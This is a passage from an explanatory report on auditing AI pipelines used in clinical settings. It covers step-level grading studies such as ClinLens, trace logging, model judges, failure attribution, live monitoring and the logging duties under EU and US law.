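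The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation for regulators, and requires chatbots to make clear that they are AI unless this is obvious. It does not require operators to publish their system prompts. Neither set of rules would guarantee that a patient of the invented clinic could read the instructions used to produce her rating.

Lin and colleagues propose a way to scrutinize system prompts without publishing them. Before release, operators would submit their prompts to independent auditors, who would check them confidentially against common standards. Prompts that passed could receive a public certificate, and operators whose prompts failed would get a detailed report with advice on what to fix. This would meet most objections about security and trade secrets, although operators would have to trust the auditors to keep the prompts safe.

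Reviewing only the wording could still mislead the auditors, as it would have with the ignored jigsaw instruction and So's profit objective. They would need to run the prompt on the same model, with cases from the people who will use the product, and compare results by group. A certificate should also name the prompt and model versions they tested, and lapse when either changes.

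## Auditing a chain step by step

A paired test can show that a new prompt changed a chain's final results, but not which step caused the change or whether the right answers came from sound work. In *ClinLens*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) graded both the answers and the work behind them, and the two grades often differed.

Researchers gave AI agents 126 tasks using real hospital records. For each task, an agent had to find one patient's records, pick out the right hospital episode (a particular admission, intensive-care stay or examination), match up data from different times and run an analysis. It then submitted an answer together with the files that led to it. The best system, GPT-5.6 Sol in the coding tool Codex, got 54.0% of the answers right but passed every check on only 29.4% of the tasks.

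### Right answers from invalid work

The most detailed results come from two other models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, each tested in five agent designs. The table covers 1,010 of their runs and leaves out prediction tasks, which had different checks.

| Check, in order | Runs that had passed every check so far |
|---|---|
| Files complete and readable | 932 (92.3%) |
| Right patient | 899 (89.0%) |
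| Right hospital episode | 59 (5.8%) |

None of the last 59 runs passed the later checks on timing and analysis. The faults the researchers inspected included duplicate links between chest X-rays and admissions, which distort the data before analysis starts. Still, when 93% of the runs that reach a check fail it, the check may be too strict or the task unclear. Zhu and colleagues also favoured tasks that had proved difficult before, so runs on ordinary tasks would probably fail less often.

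Of all 1,260 runs, including those on prediction tasks, 194 ended in a right answer, and 111 of those had an invalid workflow. In 55 of the 111, the workflow first failed at the hospital episode. The published rates imply that all 55 came from one type of task, which looked for patterns within an admission. Agents answered 92% of these tasks correctly without producing a single valid workflow. Perhaps the answer hardly depends on which records the agent links, or perhaps the check is stricter than necessary for the question. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their checks can't be used to distinguish a lucky answer from one that the earlier fault doesn't affect.

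Such faults matter even when the answer is right, because they may make the next answer wrong. An agent that mixes up two of a patient's admissions will still report her blood type correctly, but it may get her weight at discharge wrong.

Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *From Scores to Steps*, found a similar gap in medical calculations, such as estimating kidney function from a patient's notes. They separately graded the formula, the values taken from the notes, the arithmetic and the final answer. GPT-4o scored 62.7% when only the final answer counted and 43.6% when every step had to be right. Stricter rounding may explain part of the drop, because the usual grading accepts any answer within 5% of the correct one.

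### What ordered scoring hides

Both studies score the steps in order and record the first failure. An operator then knows where to start looking, but an early failure can hide later ones.

Suppose the invented clinic labels 1,000 messages. The extraction step gets the facts wrong in 100 of them, and the summarising step makes a mistake of its own in 80. The ordered score counts only the first failure in each message, so if 60 of those 80 messages already had wrong facts, it shows 100 failures for extraction and only 20 for summarising. If the clinic then repairs the extraction step completely and the summarising step keeps making the same mistakes, the summarising count rises from 20 to 80, and the repair appears to have caused new mistakes.

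The clinic can avoid this confusion by labeling every step in a sample of messages, including the steps that follow a failure. It can then report how often each step is the first to fail and how often it makes a mistake of its own.

### Drawing the chain and storing traces

An audit starts with a diagram of the chain showing what each step receives. The diagram should include ordinary software and people as well as model calls. At the invented clinic, it would show that the rating step never sees the patient's message. For AI Consult, it would show the loop that arises when clinicians copy suggestions into the record.

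The operator then needs a trace of each run. A useful trace contains the following for every step:

| Record | Fault that it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The exact input, including the system prompt and its version | Missing facts, or old instructions that software has added |
| The model's release and settings | A model update that nobody announced |
| Each source and its date | A medication list from three years ago |
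| The full output and any tool calls | An order that appears in a note but never reached the pharmacy |
| The software rules that ran | A message that the software cut short or sent the wrong way |
| Edits by staff | Model text that a later step treats as a clinician's finding |

Many logs contain only each step's outputs. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects diagnosis, using 220 failed runs from three agent systems. They used a model-based tool to identify the step responsible for each failure. It succeeded 17% of the time with outputs alone and 30% with full traces. Removing only the inputs from the full traces lowered the rate to 19%, while removing only the description of the system and its settings lowered it to 23%. An operator that can't store everything should therefore prioritize each step's inputs.

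### Labeling the steps

A reviewer can check each step's output against both the step's own input and the original case. A summary that faithfully repeats a wrong list of facts is right given its input but wrong given the case. The first wrong step is the earliest one whose output is wrong given its own input.

That step is not always the one to repair. Chen and colleagues instead look for the earliest point where failure becomes inevitable. If one step invents a fact and a later step is supposed to check facts, they blame the checking step for missing it. This rule is sensible for deciding whether a safeguard worked, but it could lead an operator to keep improving the safeguard and leave the source of the errors alone. Even experts disagree about where a run went wrong. When Chen and colleagues' annotators worked independently, their agreement on the step was 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement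 and 0 is what chance would produce.

Labeling also takes time. At one minute per output, a nurse would need 67 hours a week to label all four steps for 1,000 messages, but ten hours for a random sample of 150. The sample should include messages with a correct final rating, or the clinic will never find the kind of hidden fault that ClinLens exposed.

A model can do some of this work. Wang and colleagues compared a model judge with human graders on 46 of the calculations. The table shows how often each pair gave a step the same label.

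| Graders | Formula | Values from the notes | Arithmetic | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 84.8% | 84.8% | 89.1% | 95.7% |
| Model and expert | 90.2% | 78.3% | 88.1% | 97.8% |
| Non-expert and expert | 72.3% | 78.1% | 66.6% | 91.3% |

The model agreed with experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, except on the values. Each question is worth about two points here. Simple agreement can also make a judge look more reliable than it is. Two graders who each pass 90% of outputs at random will still agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²).

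The model was worse at explaining failures than at noticing them. Non-experts agreed with the experts more often than the model did on all six types of error compared. For arithmetic errors, non-experts agreed with the experts 95.7% of the time, and the model did 73.9% of the time.

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 134 studies and describes several biases of model judges, which may favour the first of two answers, a longer answer, fluent but weak reasoning, or the output of a related model. Operators can reduce these biases by shuffling the answers, hiding which model wrote each one, controlling length and combining several judgements. Combining judgements helps less when the judges make the same mistakes.

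An operator can also measure a judge's errors and correct for them:

true fault rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Suppose a judge flags 12% of the clinic's summaries. It flags 80% of the faulty summaries and 5% of the good ones in a sample that nurses have labeled. The true fault rate is then about (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 9.3%. The clinic should measure the judge's errors separately for each group of patients. If the judge misses more faults when patients write in a second language, applying the same correction to every group would make the service look fairer than it is.

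### How often models name the faulty step

Finding the one step that caused a failure is harder than grading a step against a known answer. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave recent models the logs of failed runs and asked them to identify the step that caused the failure. The short logs averaged 9 steps and the long ones averaged 29.

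| Model | Right step, short logs | Right step, long logs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 50.8% | 35.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.8% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42.9% | 28.6% |

The percentages are consistent with a test of 63 short logs and 28 long ones, so Opus 4.8's lead on long logs is a single log. All five models did much better than random guessing, but even the best was wrong on almost half of the short logs.

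The models were better at naming the component responsible, such as the planner or the web browser, than the exact step. Opus 5 named the correct component for 66.7% of the short logs and 82.1% of the long ones. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports the same pattern for every method tested. Each component in the clinic's chain runs only once, so naming the component also identifies the step, which should make the task easier than in these logs.

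Early faults are especially hard to locate. In one of the systems that Chen and colleagues studied, their tool identified the right step for 8% of the failures that began in the first third of a run and 52% of those that began in the last third. A bad plan may look reasonable until a later search returns nothing. In these tests, Chen and colleagues also gave the tool the correct final answer, which nobody knows in advance in live use. Without it, accuracy across the three systems fell from 30% to 26%.

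Zheng and colleagues found that small open models contain more information about the fault than their answers show. A simple classifier that read the internal activity of Qwen 2.5 7B identified the right step in 47.6% of the short logs, compared with 14.3% for the best of three prompts. The comparison somewhat favors the classifier, which was trained on labeled examples. The classifier also needs access to the model's internals, which commercial services do not offer.

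Speed also matters when a product produces thousands of traces. *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) describes a small specialised model, unrelated to ClinLens, that takes 79% less time than the fastest method based on a language model and identifies the step at fault more accurately. For now, though, an operator should use such tools only to decide which traces a person reads first, and leave the diagnosis to that person.

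### Planting errors and replacing steps

Labels show where a mistake first appears, but not whether it changed the result. The operator can test this by experimenting on copies of past cases.

One way to test the chain is to plant known errors, as Singh and Pawar did in company accounts. The clinic might change "since yesterday" to "since last year" in the list of facts, or delete the mention of the tablets. Deletions deserve as much attention as false statements, because omissions were the more common problem in GPT-4's clinical notes. At each later step, the clinic should record separately whether the error is still there and whether anything flagged it.

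The opposite experiment replaces one step's output with a correct version and lets the rest of the chain run. Suppose nurses write correct lists of facts and correct summaries for 200 past messages:

| Version of the chain | Wrong ratings |
|---|---|
| Normal | 40 |
| With correct facts | 22 |
| With correct summaries | 12 |

Replacing the extracted facts with correct ones removes 18 errors, and replacing the summaries with correct ones removes another 10. The remaining 12 arise in the rating step, even when its input is correct. The extraction step is therefore the most promising one to repair first.

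Replacement and ordered scoring count overlapping faults differently. If the extraction and rating steps both fail on the same message, ordered scoring attributes the error to extraction because it failed first. The replacement experiment attributes it to the rating step because the output is still wrong when the correct facts are supplied. A large difference between the two results suggests that many messages have more than one fault.

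The clinic has to run each version several times, as in a paired test. The nurses' summaries may also be clearer than anything the model would write, in which case a realistic repair will help less.

Wang and colleagues did something similar when they gave models tools for two steps of their calculations. One tool looked up the formula, and the other ran the arithmetic as code. Running the arithmetic as code can't correct a wrong formula, and in one comparison accuracy was 25.6% with only the code, 53.1% with only the formula lookup and 64.7% with both.

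Chen and colleagues' tool could also test its diagnosis by re-running a system from the suspect step. With re-running, it named the correct step in 33% of the 220 failures, up from 30% without it. That difference is only six failures and could be due to chance.

Hand-off checks work best early, as in the financial chain. Once an agent has averaged blood results from two admissions, nobody can tell from the average that the agent mixed them. Before then, a few lines of ordinary software could compare the admission numbers. At the clinic, the best place for a check is right after extraction, where it can compare the extracted facts with the patient's own words.

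### Silent running and live monitoring

Before launch, an operator can run the whole chain on real cases without showing anyone the results, as AI Consult did in shadow mode. This is safe, and it lets the clinic compare the model's ratings with the decisions of nurses who haven't seen them. After launch, nurses' decisions may drift towards the model's ratings. The clinic also needs a cautious first period of live use to see how staff respond to the advice.

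After launch, many operators rely on users to report mistakes, but this can reveal very little. Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, describe an assistant that finds and summarises information in patients' records at Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels. During a one-month pilot, 28 physicians rated 5.8% of its replies. The hospital then opened the assistant to all physicians, nurses and students, and 1,028 people held 14,910 conversations in about five months. They left only 190 ratings, covering fewer than 1% of the replies.

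The ratings are also hard to interpret. In the pilot, one physician gave a reply a thumbs-up but commented that it had misreported an eye operation. Nobody rated any of the notes the assistant helped write, although these made up 15% of its use. A lack of feedback could mean that the assistant works well or that staff are busy.

Griot and colleagues therefore suggest checking a random sample of conversations. If 2% of replies contain a serious error, a random sample of 150 replies has a 95% chance of including at least one. An operator can sample risky cases more heavily as long as it weights the results. If the clinic reads all 50 messages near the cut-off and 50 of the other 950, each error found in the second group counts as 19 errors.

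The clinic also needs a rule for sending uncertain cases to a nurse. The rule can use a confidence score, but it should also use signs of error that software can check, such as a medicine missing from the summary or two runs that disagree. Suppose 50 of the week's 1,000 ratings are wrong, and the rule sends 100 messages to a nurse, including 30 of the 50 with wrong ratings. Choosing 100 messages at random would catch about five. The other 20 errors go out without a nurse's review, and the clinic will only learn about them by sampling messages that the rule let through.

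Someone has to act on the cases the rule selects. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns companies that an organisation chart does not prove human oversight. Evidence of oversight includes a named reviewer with the authority to decide, a defined trigger for stepping in, and a record of what happened.

Performance can drift even if nobody edits a prompt. The developer may update the model, the clinic's reference documents may go out of date, or a flu season may bring different patients. If the service normally picks 100 patients a week for a call, chance alone will usually keep the count between about 81 and 119. The earlier shift of 0.1 points, which left 12 patients without a call, would lower the count to 88, which is within that range and would attract no attention. But over four weeks the total would be 352 instead of 400, a gap that chance would rarely produce.

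A fall in calls doesn't show whether the service or the patients changed. The clinic can find out by running the same set of old messages through the chain every week. If the ratings of those messages change, something in the chain has changed. If they stay the same, the new messages are more likely to be the cause of the fall.

Saint-Luc tries to catch problems with a new model before most staff use it. The hospital tests the model on medical exam questions and its own tasks, then gives it to a group of experienced physicians for a fixed period. It releases the model to everyone or rejects it, depending on the physicians' feedback. It also records which version of the model produced each reply.

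### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act gives different duties to providers, which develop an AI system and put it on the market, and deployers, which use one in their work. An operator that sells a clinical product is usually a provider in this sense, and the clinic that buys it is a deployer. A hospital that builds its own assistant may be both.

High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically, according to Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*. Providers must keep those logs for at least six months, and Springlex's *Article 72* (2024) also requires them to collect and analyse data on how the system performs after release. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to monitor the system, keep the logs for at least six months, and report risks and incidents. An event log may contain much less than a full trace, so an operator could comply and still be unable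 to find a faulty step.

These duties do not apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026) sets out the dates in an amendment that took effect in July 2026:

| Type of high-risk system | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses, such as hiring and education | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

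One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. By October 2026, only one standard, on quality management, had appeared, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline the European Parliament keeps up to date. Systems already on the market can avoid the new duties until their design changes significantly. It is unclear whether rewriting a system prompt would count as such a change.

Medical device law already applies. EU manufacturers must monitor how their devices perform in use and report serious incidents. Saint-Luc registered its assistant with the Belgian regulator as a device the hospital made for its own use.

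The United States has no general federal law that requires operators to log what their AI products do. Federal health privacy rules require hospitals and their contractors to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic patient data. The Food and Drug Administration requires device manufacturers to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, normally within 30 days. Some software that advises clinicians is exempt from device rules if the clinicians can review the basis for its advice themselves. Software that advises patients directly, like the invented clinic's, doesn't qualify for that exemption.

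Keeping traces also creates a privacy risk, because a complete trace contains everything the patient wrote. Data-protection law overrides the AI Act's minimum storage period where the two conflict. To protect patients during the pilot, the Saint-Luc researchers classified conversations by their first message and title and did not read the replies. This showed what physicians used the assistant for, but not whether its answers were right.

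An operator can limit access to traces, delete the full text sooner than the version numbers and scores, and replace names with codes. Removing more than names may remove information that an auditor needs. For example, Saint-Luc's software attaches a date to each diagnosis and medicine so that the model can take the age of the information into account. If the operator strips those dates from the trace, an auditor cannot tell whether the model relied on a prescription that ended years ago.
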